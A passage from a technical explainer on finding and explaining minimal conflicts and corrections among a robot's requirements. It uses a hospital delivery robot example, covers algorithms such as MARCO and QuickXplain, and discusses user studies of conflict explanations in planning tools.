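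Hard goals also go in the background. If the staff will not give up the emergency reserve, E goes there, and the program looks for conflicts among the other four requirements, which must fit in the remaining 45 minutes. It can find the conflicts AB, AC and BCD. The minimal corrections are AB, AC, AD and BC, the four in the earlier table that do not include E.

### Finding all the conflicts

Breaking one conflict may leave others. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, found that most of the faulty specifications they examined had more than one minimal conflict. Checking every subset of the requirements would find every minimal conflict, but n requirements have 2ⁿ subsets. The hospital robot's five requirements have 32 subsets, and a list of 30 requirements has more than a billion.

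CAMUS, an algorithm by Liffiton and Sakallah, first finds all the minimal correction sets, then computes their minimal hitting sets, which are the conflicts (*An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, 2025). If there are too many correction sets to list, it may never reach the second step.

MARCO, by Liffiton and colleagues, produces conflicts as it goes. According to *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (2016), its developers wanted to obtain at least some conflicts in cases where listing all of them is infeasible. It repeats these steps:

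1. Choose a set of requirements that earlier answers have not settled, and that cannot grow without becoming a settled one.
2. Check it. If it is achievable, the requirements outside it form a minimal correction set. All its subsets are achievable too, so mark them as settled.
3. If it is not achievable, shrink it to a minimal conflict, for example by deletion filtering or QuickXplain. Every set that contains this conflict also conflicts, so mark those as settled.
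4. Stop when every set is settled.

On the hospital list, the program starts with ABCDE. If it uses deletion filtering from A to E, it shrinks this set to BCDE. It might then choose ABCD, which shrinks to ABD, and ABCE, which shrinks to ACE. ABC and ABE come next and are already minimal. The largest unsettled sets are now CDE, BDE, BCE, BCD, ADE, ACD and AB. The robot has time for each of these sets, so they give the seven corrections, and the search ends.

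The program has chosen 12 sets, one for each conflict and correction. It has run 31 checks, including those made while shrinking sets, which is only one fewer than testing all 32 subsets would take. The method becomes worthwhile on longer lists of requirements, where one check can show whether thousands or millions of sets conflict.

Shrinking is often the slow part because MARCO starts from sets that are as large as possible. ReMUS, a related algorithm from *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017), is designed to save time by working on progressively smaller sets. Which algorithm is faster depends on the problem. Chen, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Extraction in Probabilistic Datalog Analyses*, compared both with their own program, PPProbe, on the output of tools that look for software faults. These tools can report two faults that could never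 occur together, and the task was to find such contradictions within 30 minutes. On tests for leaks of secret data, PPProbe found on average 6.6 times as many conflicts as MARCO and 18 times as many as ReMUS.

PPProbe had an advantage because it used information about how the tools had derived each result. It could turn one conflict into others by replacing a fact with the facts it was derived from, without calling the solver again. This suggests that a specialised program could also do better for planning or robotics, but the experiment did not cover those.

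### How many conflicts there can be

The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Suppose a robot has 20 deliveries of six minutes each and 60 minutes of battery. It has time for any ten, so any eleven form a minimal conflict. That makes 167,960 minimal conflicts, one for each choice of eleven deliveries. There are also 184,756 minimal corrections, one for each choice of ten deliveries to cancel. No algorithm can list all the conflicts quickly, because there are so many. The list would also be too long to read, and "there is time for only ten of the 20 deliveries" gives the same information.

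Finding one conflict takes far fewer checks, at most one for each requirement after the first check of the whole list. Finding the smallest correction is much harder. He and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Even with a complete list of conflicts, the program must find a smallest hitting set, which is also NP-hard. A greedy program repeatedly removes the requirement that breaks the most remaining conflicts. It is fast, and its answer exceeds the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor.

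Going through the conflicts doesn't avoid the worst case either. *A Final Determination of the Complexity of Current Formulations of Model-Based Diagnosis* shows that Reiter's method replaces one exponential problem with two that the program must solve in sequence. The approach works well when conflicts are few and small, or when the requirements fall into unrelated groups that a program can handle separately.

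Each consistency check can also take a lot of computation, so the total depends on more than the number of checks. Reiter notes that for first-order logic, which can describe unlimited collections of objects, no procedure can decide consistency in every case.

### What the program checks

The algorithms above need only a yes-or-no answer for each set of requirements, so they can work with many kinds of objectives as long as another program supplies that answer.

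| Setting | What the check looks for | Usual name for a minimal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Logical constraints | Values of true and false that satisfy every formula | Minimal unsatisfiable subset |
| Linear programming | Numbers that satisfy every equation and inequality | Irreducible infeasible subsystem |
| Planning | A sequence of actions that achieves every goal | Minimal unsolvable goal subset |
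| Reactive systems | A controller that succeeds in every permitted environment | Minimal unrealizable core |

For logical constraints, a satisfiability solver checks whether they conflict. Rodler's small example has five statements: B is true, A is false, C is false, B implies A, and B implies C. The two minimal conflicts are "B is true", "B implies A" and "A is false", and "B is true", "B implies C" and "C is false". Both include "B is true", so withdrawing that statement alone restores consistency.

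A linear program describes a problem by equations and inequalities. For the hospital robot, the battery limit is

30a + 25b + 20c + 10d + 15e ≤ 60,

where each variable lies between 0 and 1, and delivering the medicines means a = 1. Russo and colleagues note that researchers in optimisation have studied the same repair problem under other names, such as "maximum feasible subsystem", since the early 1990s. This form also makes it clear that someone has to decide what the program may question. If the battery limit is one of the candidates, it appears in all five conflicts, and removing it is a correction of size one. That could be a useful suggestion for next year's budget, but it is no help with tonight's round, for which the limit belongs in the background.

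In planning, the check is a search for a plan within the budget. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* includes an example with two trucks, each with three units of fuel, and 11 wishes a user might have for the plan. Some are deliveries and others are preferences about the route, such as using the same truck for two packages. There are ten minimal conflicts: five with two wishes, four with three and one with four. Two of the 11 wishes appear in none of them. By the hitting-set relation, those two appear in no minimal correction either, so the user never has to give them up to satisfy the others. The tool answers users' questions using such lists of conflicts.

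Reactive systems, such as a controller that responds to people and doors, need a stricter check, because the environment may act in whatever way makes the requirements hardest to meet. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) uses the example of an arbiter, a controller that shares a resource between two clients. One rule requires the arbiter to eventually grant the first client's requests, and another requires the same for the second client. Each conflicts with a third rule, so the designer can resolve the conflicts by dropping either the third rule or both of the others.

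Specifications for reactive systems also contain assumptions about the environment, such as "doors eventually open again". Adding an assumption can make the controller's task easier, whereas adding a guarantee makes it harder, so the program has to hold the assumptions fixed while it removes guarantees to keep the check monotone. Maoz and Shalom use this monotonicity in QuickCore, which finds one unrealizable core, and Punch, which finds all of them.

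### Using a language model for the check

For requirements that exist only in plain language, which no solver can examine, He and colleagues used QuickXplain with a language model as the check. The program prompts the model to classify whether a group of statements is coherent, narrows down a conflict, removes a statement, and repeats until the model classifies the remaining set as consistent.

Asking the model about two statements at a time cannot establish that the whole set is consistent. In the hospital example, the robot has time for any two requirements but not for all five, so all ten pairwise checks would pass even though the full set conflicts. Work by He and colleagues shows that much larger sets can also have this property.

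They tested the method on sets of about 30 factual claims with planted contradictions, and compared it with asking the model once for the largest coherent subset. On sets made from VitaminC, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims when asked once and 97% with QuickXplain. On sets from FEVER, another fact-checking collection, it kept slightly more when asked once (98%) than with QuickXplain (96%). Searching for conflicts helps most when the model would otherwise discard too many valid claims. However, every planted conflict in the VitaminC sets was between two claims, so those results are little evidence of how well the method finds contradictions that appear only among three or more.

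A language model's judgements may also not be monotone. The model might judge three instructions contradictory, then accept the same three after a fourth is added. The proof that QuickXplain returns a minimal conflict then does not apply. He and colleagues acknowledge this. They called the model once per check and did not repeat calls to reduce errors.

### Limits of the results

All these results depend on the model of the situation, and small errors in it can change them. The medicine, meal and sample tasks (ACD) take exactly 60 minutes together, as do linen, meals and the reserve (BCE). If the battery lasted 59 minutes instead of 60, both groups would become minimal conflicts, and BCDE would no longer be minimal because it contains BCE. Two of the seven corrections, AD and BE, would stop working. A program that reports only the names of the conflicting requirements doesn't show that a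 one-minute difference could change the results.

Timeouts can also cause errors, because a planner that searches for ten minutes without finding a plan has not proved that none exists. Suppose deletion filtering tries removing each requirement in order from A to E, and the planner times out on CDE, even though those three requirements together need only 45 minutes. If the program treats the timeout as a conflict, it discards B and eventually wrongly reports that meals, samples and the reserve cannot fit together.

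It is safer to treat a timeout as "possibly achievable" and keep the requirement. The final set still conflicts, because the program discards a requirement only after proving that the others conflict. But the set may include redundant requirements, so the program should not call it minimal. The program should offer a correction only after finding a plan for the remaining requirements, because a timeout doesn't show that they are achievable together.

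Restoring consistency also doesn't show that the remaining requirements are correct. Russo and colleagues give an example with 14 statistical test results that could not all be true, and five were wrong. An older method discarded the weakest results until the rest were consistent. It kept nine, two of which were false, and discarded two true ones. A similar mistake in the hospital would be to remove the linen and meal requirements and keep the badly worded reserve requirement.

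None of these methods can find a conflict inside a single weighted reward. They start their search from a failed check, and here no check fails because some behaviour always scores highest. With the hospital's values, the planner gives up linen and meals for a higher total reward and reports no conflict.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* avoids this by keeping the user's wishes separate instead of adding them into one score. People who already have a reward function could similarly set a minimum for each part, such as "deliver all the linen" or "keep at least 15 minutes in reserve". The program can then test whether the minimums are achievable together, but someone has to choose them first.

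## Explaining a conflict to a person, and whether it helps

The hospital robot has five minimal conflict sets and seven minimal correction sets. A nurse who asks why the linen hasn't arrived needs only a small part of that information, in a form that answers her question. Planning tools can compute the conflicts and corrections in advance and look up the relevant ones for each question.

Fouilhé and colleagues support six types of question, which they collected in an interview with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Two apply when no plan exists, and the other four apply when a plan exists but leaves something out.

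### When there is no plan

If the staff insist on all five requirements, the planner finds no plan. The staff can then ask two questions.

- "Why is there no plan?" The answer is every minimal conflict among the requirements they insist on: ABC, ABD, ABE, ACE and BCDE.
- "How can I make the task solvable?" The answer is every minimal correction: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BE and CDE.

The list of conflicts and the list of corrections look alike, but the staff have to read them differently. They must give up either at least one member of every conflict or every member of one correction.

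Some people misread the conflicts. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper about an experiment with a planning tool, three participants asked whether satisfying one goal in a conflict excludes just one of the others or all of them. The paper's answer is "all", but a minimal conflict excludes the others only as a group. In the conflict ABD, delivering the linen rules out doing both the medicines and the samples, but the robot still has time for either. Fouilhé and colleagues give their language model a clearer wording, that the user can achieve any two of these goals together but not all three.

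### When the plan leaves something out

Suppose the staff now have a plan that delivers the medicines, collects the samples and keeps the reserve (ADE, 55 minutes). Someone asks about the linen. Let Q be the requirements in the question, here just B, and let T be the requirements that the current plan meets. The program computes

min⊆ { C \ Q : C is a minimal conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ Q }.

The formula selects the conflicts that involve only the linen and things already in the plan, then removes the linen from each. "min⊆" then discards any set that contains a smaller one in the list. ABC, ACE and BCDE drop out because they include the meals, which the plan doesn't deliver. Removing the linen from the remaining two, ABD and ABE, leaves AD and AE.

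For "how can I get it?", the program starts from the corrections instead. With F as the requirements that the plan does not meet, it computes

min⊆ { M \ F : M is a minimal correction and M ∩ Q = ∅ }.

The corrections that keep the linen are AC, AD, AE and CDE. The robot isn't delivering meals anyway, so crossing out C leaves A, AD, AE and DE. AD and AE are redundant because giving up A alone is enough, so the answer is A or DE.

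| Question | Answer from the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Why is the linen not delivered? | It conflicts with medicines and samples together, and with medicines and the reserve together. |
| What if I insist on it? | The round could no longer include both medicines and samples, and it could no longer include both medicines and the reserve. |
| Can I have it as well? | Not without giving something up. |
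| How can I get it? | Give up the medicines, or give up both the samples and the reserve. |

The first three answers use the same sets in different words. Fouilhé and colleagues answer "can I have it?" with yes or no, assuming the user doesn't want to lose anything already in the plan. They base this on sample answers from human planners, who never considered dropping a goal that the plan already met. "It is not possible" alone could mislead someone who would happily give up the samples and the reserve.

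The same rules apply to questions about several requirements at once. If the staff ask for both linen and meals, the "why" answer is A and DE, meaning that having linen and meals together rules out the medicines and also rules out having both the samples and the reserve. The "how" answer is AD or AE, so they must give up the medicines and either the samples or the reserve. In the six-person pilot study in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, participants could ask about only one goal at a time, and all who commented agreed that asking about up to three would sometimes be more useful.

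The explanation needs different wording in two cases. In the first, the program finds no conflict, so the robot can meet the extra requirement without giving up another goal. This happens because the planner in these tools accepts any plan that meets the selected goals instead of looking for the best one. For example, a plan with only the medicines and the reserve takes 45 minutes, so someone who asks about the samples will learn that there is time for them. In the second case, the requirements in the question conflict with each other. Medicines, linen and meals together take 75 minutes, so the robot can't fit in all three even if it drops every other goal.

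### Requirements met by chance

A plan often meets requirements that nobody selected. Suppose the staff insist only on the medicines, and the planner happens to return the same plan as before, which also includes the samples and the reserve. The staff then ask why the robot isn't delivering linen.

The tool in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that reports the main experiment, checks the linen against the selected requirements only. Medicines and linen take 55 minutes, so the tool would answer, "Actually yes, we can satisfy" the linen requirement as well. If the staff then select the linen, the new plan loses both the samples and the reserve. Under the rule of Fouilhé and colleagues, the answer covers everything in the current plan, so the staff would learn about both losses before selecting the linen.

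One participant in the 2020 pilot preferred the shorter answer, which covered only the goals the user had selected. That preference is reasonable if the unselected goals don't matter, but people may leave a goal unselected because the plan already meets it. They might not think to protect the emergency reserve, for example.

### What a single alternative would miss

All these answers are contrastive explanations, which explain why the plan is one way and not another by stating what the alternative would give up. The program could also show one alternative plan. If the nurse asks about the linen, it could display a round with linen, samples and the reserve (50 minutes). The nurse would see that this round leaves out the medicines and might conclude that including linen always means dropping them. In fact, the robot has time for both if it drops the samples and the reserve.

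Eifler and colleagues explain in their workshop paper that an alternative plan shows what happens in one case, whereas a conflict describes what every plan that meets the requested goal has in common. The alternative plan is easier to picture and shows details, such as the route, that a list of goals leaves out.

### Choosing which conflicts to show

The rules above remove irrelevant conflicts, but dozens can remain in a larger task. Participants in the 2020 pilot, all planning researchers, found answers with several conflicts hard to read.

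Fouilhé and colleagues point out that a single set is enough to answer any of the questions. This works well for corrections, because the staff can act on one without seeing the others, but less well for conflicts, because others may remain after the staff resolve one. A tool that shows one conflict should therefore also either show how many others there are or offer a complete correction.

The most common way to choose which conflict to show is by size. According to *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), shorter explanations are easier to understand, but finding the smallest conflict takes a lot of computation, and standard solvers such as CPLEX quickly return one that may not be the smallest. The smallest conflict is also not always the most informative. In the hospital example, choosing the smallest conflict would leave out BCDE, the only one that shows why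 cancelling the medicines isn't enough.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* also proposes showing only the conflicts that contain something the user has just added. Suppose the staff had selected medicines, linen and samples, which already conflict, and then added the reserve. The program would show ABE and leave out ABD. This directs attention to the latest change, but if the staff removed the reserve again, they would still have the older conflict. If the previous selection was achievable, the filter removes nothing, because every conflict must contain a new requirement.

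If users have ranked their goals, the program can use the ranking to choose. Fouilhé and colleagues credit this approach to Junker's 2004 work. If a hospital would never give up the reserve, a correction that requires giving it up is useless, however short. But people may not know their ranking until they have seen some conflicts.

A summary can replace the list. Some participants in the 2021 study said they used the explanations to work out which goals conflicted most often. A program could count this directly. For the robot, medicines and linen each appear in four of the five conflicts, meals and the reserve in three, and samples in two. The count suggests where to start but doesn't give a solution. Removing the linen resolves four conflicts but leaves the fifth, ACE.

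In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), participants read a dialogue in which one person had to explain why a delivery plan with an added condition was impossible. Of the 39 people whose responses counted, 94.8% preferred a concise explanation to a list of candidate plans with the fault in each. The study did not test whether the concise explanation helped people understand the problem better or fix it.

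Preferences also depend on what people have tried. Several participants in the 2021 study who were given no explanations said they would have liked to see all the conflicts. The three tasks had between 25 and 102 conflicts each, and Eifler and colleagues considered a full list unwieldy even at that size. Others wanted pictures, such as colours on the map to mark what conflicts, or a timeline that fills up as they select tasks. For the robot, a 60-minute bar with the selected jobs laid along it would explain all five conflicts at once.

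### Listing conflicts or offering achievable combinations

A program can tell people which choices conflict, and it can also offer them combinations that don't. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that does both. In its example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, is planning the response to a small fire. The tool suggests a plan, and the chief proposes an alternative with four actions: send small fire engines, send big ones, post on social media, and address the press. In the tool's model, sending the small engines rules out sending the big ones afterwards, and posting on social media rules out addressing the press.

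RADAR-X can respond to the proposal in three ways.

| Response | What the chief sees |
|---|---|
| Closest plan | One plan that keeps as much of the proposal as possible, here the small engines and the press statement |
| Conflict sets | Two pairs, small or big engines and post or press statement, with a choice to make in each |
| Maximal plausible sets | The largest combinations that work, from which the chief chooses one |

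The closest plan requires the least reading, but the chief may have cared more about the two actions it left out. The proposal doesn't show which actions matter most to the chief, so several more rounds of proposals may follow. The other two responses let the chief make that choice directly. All three took about the same time to compute, with this proposal taking roughly 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

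Which list is shorter depends on how the conflicts are arranged. The fire chief has two separate pairs, which give two conflicts and four maximal combinations. Ten separate pairs would give ten conflicts but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maximal combinations, so the list of conflicts would be much easier to go through. If a robot has ten deliveries in the east wing and ten in the west, but time to visit only one wing, every east delivery conflicts with every west one. That gives 100 conflicts but only two maximal combinations. A program can compute both lists and show the shorter one.

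Resolving conflicts one at a time can also make people give up more than necessary. Suppose the hospital staff drop the meals to resolve ABC, then the samples to resolve ABD, then the linen to resolve ABE. This removes all five conflicts and leaves the robot with 45 minutes of work. But with the linen gone, the ten-minute sample collection fits again, so the staff didn't need to drop it. After the last choice, a program should check whether it can restore anything. Maximal combinations avoid this problem because nothing more fits into any of them.

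In an experiment with 35 students, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether people want contrastive explanations at all, not which response helps them more. Each student chose a delivery plan and then saw a different one from the system. Thirty-two asked for an explanation. Of these, 20 asked why the system had suggested its plan, and 12 asked why it had not suggested theirs.

### Why the requirements conflict

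A conflict set lists requirements that cannot all be met together, but not the reason why. The fire chief believed that a social media post and a press statement were compatible. Telling the chief to choose between them would not help much if the chief thinks the tool is mistaken.

RADAR-X has a separate kind of explanation for this. It assumes an accurate model of how the user understands the task, compares that with its own model, and searches for the smallest set of corrections that would show the user why the proposal fails. Here the correction is that the press will pick up the news once someone posts it, so the fire chief can no longer address the press separately in the model. The chief can accept this or object that the model is wrong, and an objection may reveal a false conflict caused by a missing action.

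In the students' experiment, it took two such corrections to make a student's understanding match the system's. Students who asked about the system's plan received both at once, and 42% accepted the plan. Students who asked about their own plan received one correction and could then ask for the second. Of those who got the explanation in two parts, 83% accepted the system's plan. The students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. Accepting a plan also doesn't show that a student understood it.

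Participants in the studies by Eifler and colleagues also wanted to know about the model. In the 2021 study, those who received no explanations asked about it more than about anything else. Thirteen of them had questions such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. One wanted to know why so many goals were incompatible with taking grandma shopping. Conflict sets cannot explain this, since they only show which goals are incompatible.

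The battery limit explains all five of the hospital robot's conflicts. For more complicated problems, nobody may know such a simple reason. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of explanations for a form of logic programming called answer set programming, suggests looking for a hidden "lemma", one underlying fact that accounts for the inconsistency, but reports no known way to derive such an explanation. The survey also finds it unclear how to present minimal conflicts to non-experts in general, though minimal conflicts have worked for product configuration, where a program can easily translate each one into an explanation.

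### Do conflict explanations lead to better choices?

The largest test is the 2022 experiment by Eifler and colleagues. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave them planning tasks in which they could not achieve every goal. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. Participants selected goals, then received either a plan or a message that none existed. They could keep trying for up to 30 minutes. They earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that rose with their best score.

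One group could ask why a plan did not meet a goal, or why there was no plan, and received answers based on minimal conflicts. The other group could not ask questions. Each of the three domains had 100 test runs, 50 per group.

| Domain | Task | Goals | Minimal conflicts | Advantage with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family logistics | Errands and children's activities in one afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
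| Transport | Two trucks, five packages, limited fuel | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | Collecting and sending data with limited time and energy | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

The group with explanations had the higher average score in all three domains. In transport, the groups scored about the same at first (p = 0.46 for the difference in means after nine minutes), but people without explanations stopped improving sooner, and by 18 minutes p was 0.01. In the rover domain, people with explanations were ahead early on, but the others had caught up by the end (p = 0.88), so there is no evidence of a lasting benefit there.

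The rover task may have been too hard for newcomers. Many participants came back for a second or third domain, always in the same group, and in the rover domain they did better than new participants. Among returning participants, the gap between the groups was wider but still not significant (p = 0.17 after nine minutes and 0.40 after 30). Because of the repeat visits, the 300 runs came from fewer than 300 people.

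Eifler and colleagues used small trial runs to tune the difficulty of the tasks, because people solve an easy task without help and give up on a hard one. They described the suitable range of difficulty as narrow. The experiment therefore shows that conflict explanations can help on moderately difficult tasks chosen so that help could make a difference, but it doesn't show how often real tasks are like that.

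Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every domain, including the one where the explanations made no significant difference to their scores. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has improved someone's decisions.

### People who asked no questions

Eifler and colleagues removed participants from the explanation group if they never asked a question. This removed a quarter of that group's first-time participants and none of the returning ones. The other group could not ask questions, so nobody could be removed from it for the same reason.

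This matters because the experiment assigned people to groups at random, which makes the groups similar on average in patience, interest, skill and everything else except the explanations. Removing people afterwards by a rule that applies to only one group can undo that similarity. The people removed for ignoring the questions may have been in a hurry, and people in a hurry probably score lower. Similar people in the other group stayed in the results and would have pulled that group's average down.

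A made-up example shows how much removing participants who ask no questions could bias the comparison. Suppose explanations have no effect, a quarter of people are in a hurry and reach 60% of the maximum score, and everyone else reaches 80%. The group without explanations averages 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80 = 75%. In the group offered explanations, the hurried people ask nothing and the organisers remove them, so the average is 80%, a five-point advantage caused entirely by the removal.

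The bias could also go the other way, if the people who asked nothing were good at the task and didn't need help. The reasons some participants gave in the 2021 study don't show which way it goes. One used the questions only as a last resort, when "lost", and another avoided them as "not a person who would like to ask questions". The 2021 paper suggests that people didn't ask questions because the tool was complex and they spent little time on it, which fits the first explanation better. In that paper's smaller version of the experiment, the organisers removed 11 of 50 people from the explanation group for asking nothing, and 2 of 36 from the other group for not completing the task properly. Everyone in the explanation group had to ask at least one question in a practice task, so the 11 had already tried the feature and chose not to use it again.

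The usual solution is to compare everyone in the groups they were originally assigned to, including those who ignored the explanations. That comparison would probably show a smaller benefit, but it would measure what happens when an organisation adds explanations to a tool, since some of its staff will ignore them too. The result for family logistics was significant throughout, so the explanations may well have had a real effect, but the size of the reported advantage is uncertain.

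### Templates or conversation

In a pilot for their experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues found that lay users often had trouble thinking of questions. Users kept asking the same few kinds of question and used the explanations less than intended. The researchers therefore added a language model that suggests one to three questions after each plan, such as "Can I enforce any other Bob related goals?" Users can click a suggested question to select it.

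The main experiment compared two ways of getting the same information. In the template version, 65 people chose from a fixed menu of questions and received a list of all the relevant conflicts or corrections in standard wording. In the language-model version, 66 people could click a suggested question or type their own. One instance of GPT-4.1-mini identified the type of question, a conventional program computed the answer, and a second instance put the answer into ordinary English, shortening it where necessary. Users could then ask follow-up questions.

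Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. The task had 19 goals, each worth one to three points, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. To reach the highest possible total of 27, participants had to give up a drink with friends, one of the five goals worth three points. Choosing the most valuable goals first, a common strategy in the 2022 study, would therefore steer them away from the best plan. They needed to find out which other goals conflicted with the drink.

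| Result | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean best score out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Mean number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Mean time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

The difference in scores was not significant. The reported standard deviations (4.3 and 4.4) give a rough 95% interval for the true difference, from 1.2 points worse to 1.8 points better with the language model. A large advantage is therefore unlikely on this task, but a small one in either direction is possible.

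People in the language-model group asked half as many questions, but they didn't necessarily receive less information, because one question could trigger many checks. For example, "Can I enforce any other goals?" makes the program check every goal that the user hasn't selected. When each check is counted as a query, their questions amounted to 41.7 queries on average. They also rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier.

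In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33, p = 0.007). The template group showed no such relationship (r = −0.16, p = 0.20). Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that people who engaged more with the language model performed better. But this is only a correlation, since participants chose how many questions to ask. Someone who enjoys puzzles might both ask more and score higher. That alone wouldn't explain why the relationship appeared in only one group, though the two interfaces may have encouraged different habits. For example, someone using the template version could click through the menu for every goal without reading much.

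People took 61.7% of their questions from the suggestions rather than writing their own, and half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. The benefit users reported may come from the suggestions, the shorter answers or the chance to ask follow-up questions, and the experiment cannot separate these.

This study also excluded people who never used the explanations, but it did so in both groups, which makes the comparison between the interfaces fairer than excluding them from only one. The results still don't cover people who ignore explanations, and some bias would remain if one interface discouraged more of the hurried participants from using the explanations than the other did.

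Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations, relying instead on the 2022 result that explanations of this kind are better than none. But their task had about nine times as many conflicts as the earlier family task, so possibly neither interface improved on trial and error. The template group's 20.5 points cannot be used to rule this out, because there is no score from a group without explanations to compare them with.

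The researchers also switched off the component that translates a user's new goals into temporal logic, so that everyone would work on the same task. This removed a likely source of mistakes, because language models often translate requirements wrongly. In a check of 100 questions, the model correctly identified both the question type and the goals 91% of the time. In most of the errors, it asked for an unnecessary clarification or answered a question as a follow-up when it should have called the program. Nobody measured whether the shortened explanations were correct. This is a serious gap for conflict explanations, because leaving one goal out of a three-goal conflict makes a true statement false.

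### Explanations that give amounts

The answers so far list the requirements a person would lose, but not the size of each loss. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* tests explanations that include these amounts, for a mobile robot that has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. The program looks for alternative routes that improve on one of these measures and cannot be improved further without making another worse. It then states what each alternative would gain and lose. For example, an explanation might say that a route would be five minutes shorter but have 0.4 more expected collisions, and that the robot rejected it because the time saved did not justify the extra collisions.

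Each participant received a set of priorities, expressed as penalties for each second of travel, each collision and so on. Participants then had to decide whether the robot's route was the best available for those priorities. In half the cases, the robot had planned with different priorities. This is close to checking for a misspecified objective, because the robot's plan made sense for the priorities it had used but was wrong for the user's.

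Ninety-nine participants each made three judgements. Everyone saw the route and its expected results, and about half also saw comparisons with alternatives. The comparisons multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (a coefficient of 1.34, and e^1.34 ≈ 3.8) and raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers removed seven people for failing checks that were the same for both groups, so the result isn't biased by removing only people who ignored the explanations.

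People were worse at recognising when a route didn't fit their priorities than when it did, but they were no less confident in those judgements. This resembles the affirmation bias in judgements about formal specifications. The comparisons helped people judge both kinds of route.

If the hospital robot's explanation includes amounts, staff might learn that adding the linen needs 20 more minutes than the battery has left, so a slightly larger battery wouldn't be enough. For the meals, the shortfall is 15 minutes. Staff couldn't learn this difference from the names of the conflicting requirements alone.

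### Fixed points in place of people's own aims

In all of these experiments, the organisers decided what participants should want. Eifler and colleagues and Fouilhé and colleagues both assigned points to each goal and asked people to collect as many points as possible. They did this because people recruited online have no stake in an imaginary truck's deliveries, and because points allow scores to be compared.

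But these tools are meant for people who don't yet know how much each goal is worth to them. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* acknowledges that assigning points contradicts its assumption that users' preferences are hard to express as a utility function. When the points are known, nobody needs to explore the conflicts by hand, because existing algorithms could find the best combination directly, as Eifler and colleagues note. For the hospital robot, that combination is medicines, samples and the reserve.

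The experiments therefore test whether explanations help people find a good combination for a known set of values, but not whether explanations help people work out what those values should be. Eifler and colleagues describe a user who thinks a goal is important, learns that it blocks many others, and decides that the goal matters less. In their experiment, a participant who did this would have lost points. A nurse who learns that the linen will miss the round every night might decide that linen matters more than anyone had thought, or that the hospital should stop using this robot for it. Neither response would count as a success in an experiment with fixed points.

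Because the points for each goal were fixed, and a plan earned them by meeting the goal as written, participants also had no reason to ask what a goal was for or whether it was badly worded. If they had planned the hospital robot's round, the best score would have gone to those who kept the 15-minute reserve, whether or not the robot ended up in the basement.

Studies could instead use tasks in which people already have their own preferences. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* suggests studying students as they choose their courses for the next term. Researchers could no longer rank everyone by a common score, but they could check whether students who saw the conflicts were still satisfied with their timetable a month into the term.

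## Choosing which requirement to drop or change

Once the staff know which of the hospital robot's requirements conflict, they should check that the conflict is real before giving any of them up. If it comes from a mistake in the translation or in the model of the hospital, correcting the mistake may let them keep everything they asked for.

### Finding where the fault lies

The translation is the easiest place to start, because the staff can compare each formula in a minimal conflict with the sentence it came from. If "keep the drawer locked until the robot reaches the ward" has become a formula that locks the drawer forever, they should correct the formula, not the requirement. A program can also return the conflict as feedback to the language model that wrote the formulas, as *LTLGuard* proposes.

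Even if the formulas match the sentences, the model of the situation may be wrong. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006) discuss a similar problem in decision analysis in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, where a program tries to reproduce a person's judgements with a formula. When no version of the formula fits, either the judgements contradict each other or the formula is too rigid to represent how the person judges. They expect the person to admit a misjudgement and reconsider in the first case, and to stand by every judgement in the second, where the analyst should change the formula. But a stubborn person would also refuse to reconsider, so a refusal is a reason to inspect the model but doesn't prove it wrong.

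Suppose the hospital staff insist that the robot has time for the medicines, the linen, the samples and the reserve. Inspecting the model shows that it assumes separate trips for the medicines and linen, although both go to the same ward. If one trip of 35 minutes covers both, the four requirements take 35 + 10 + 15 = 60 minutes, and the robot has to leave out only the meals. The staff should time such a trip before they change the model.

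### Ways to change the objectives

If the translation and the model are both right, the staff can drop a requirement, weaken it, change its priority or give the robot more resources.

The loss from dropping requirements is the sum of their values in the original table. Dropping linen and meals (BC) loses 4 + 2 = 6 and keeps the medicines, the samples and the reserve, which take 55 minutes. The other six minimal corrections lose between 7 (AC) and 11 (AE and CDE), so BC is the best of the seven.

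Weakening a requirement means asking for less of it. BC leaves five minutes unused, and the staff could use them for a shorter meal round, perhaps to the one ward nearest the kitchen. If the meals take 5 minutes instead of 20, then medicines, meals, samples and the reserve take 30 + 5 + 10 + 15 = 60 minutes, and only the linen must be dropped. The loss is 4 plus any value lost by shortening the meal round, so it is at most 6. The staff could instead use the five minutes for the most urgent linen and drop the meals. Either plan uses the whole battery, so a robot that runs a minute late will start to use up its emergency reserve.

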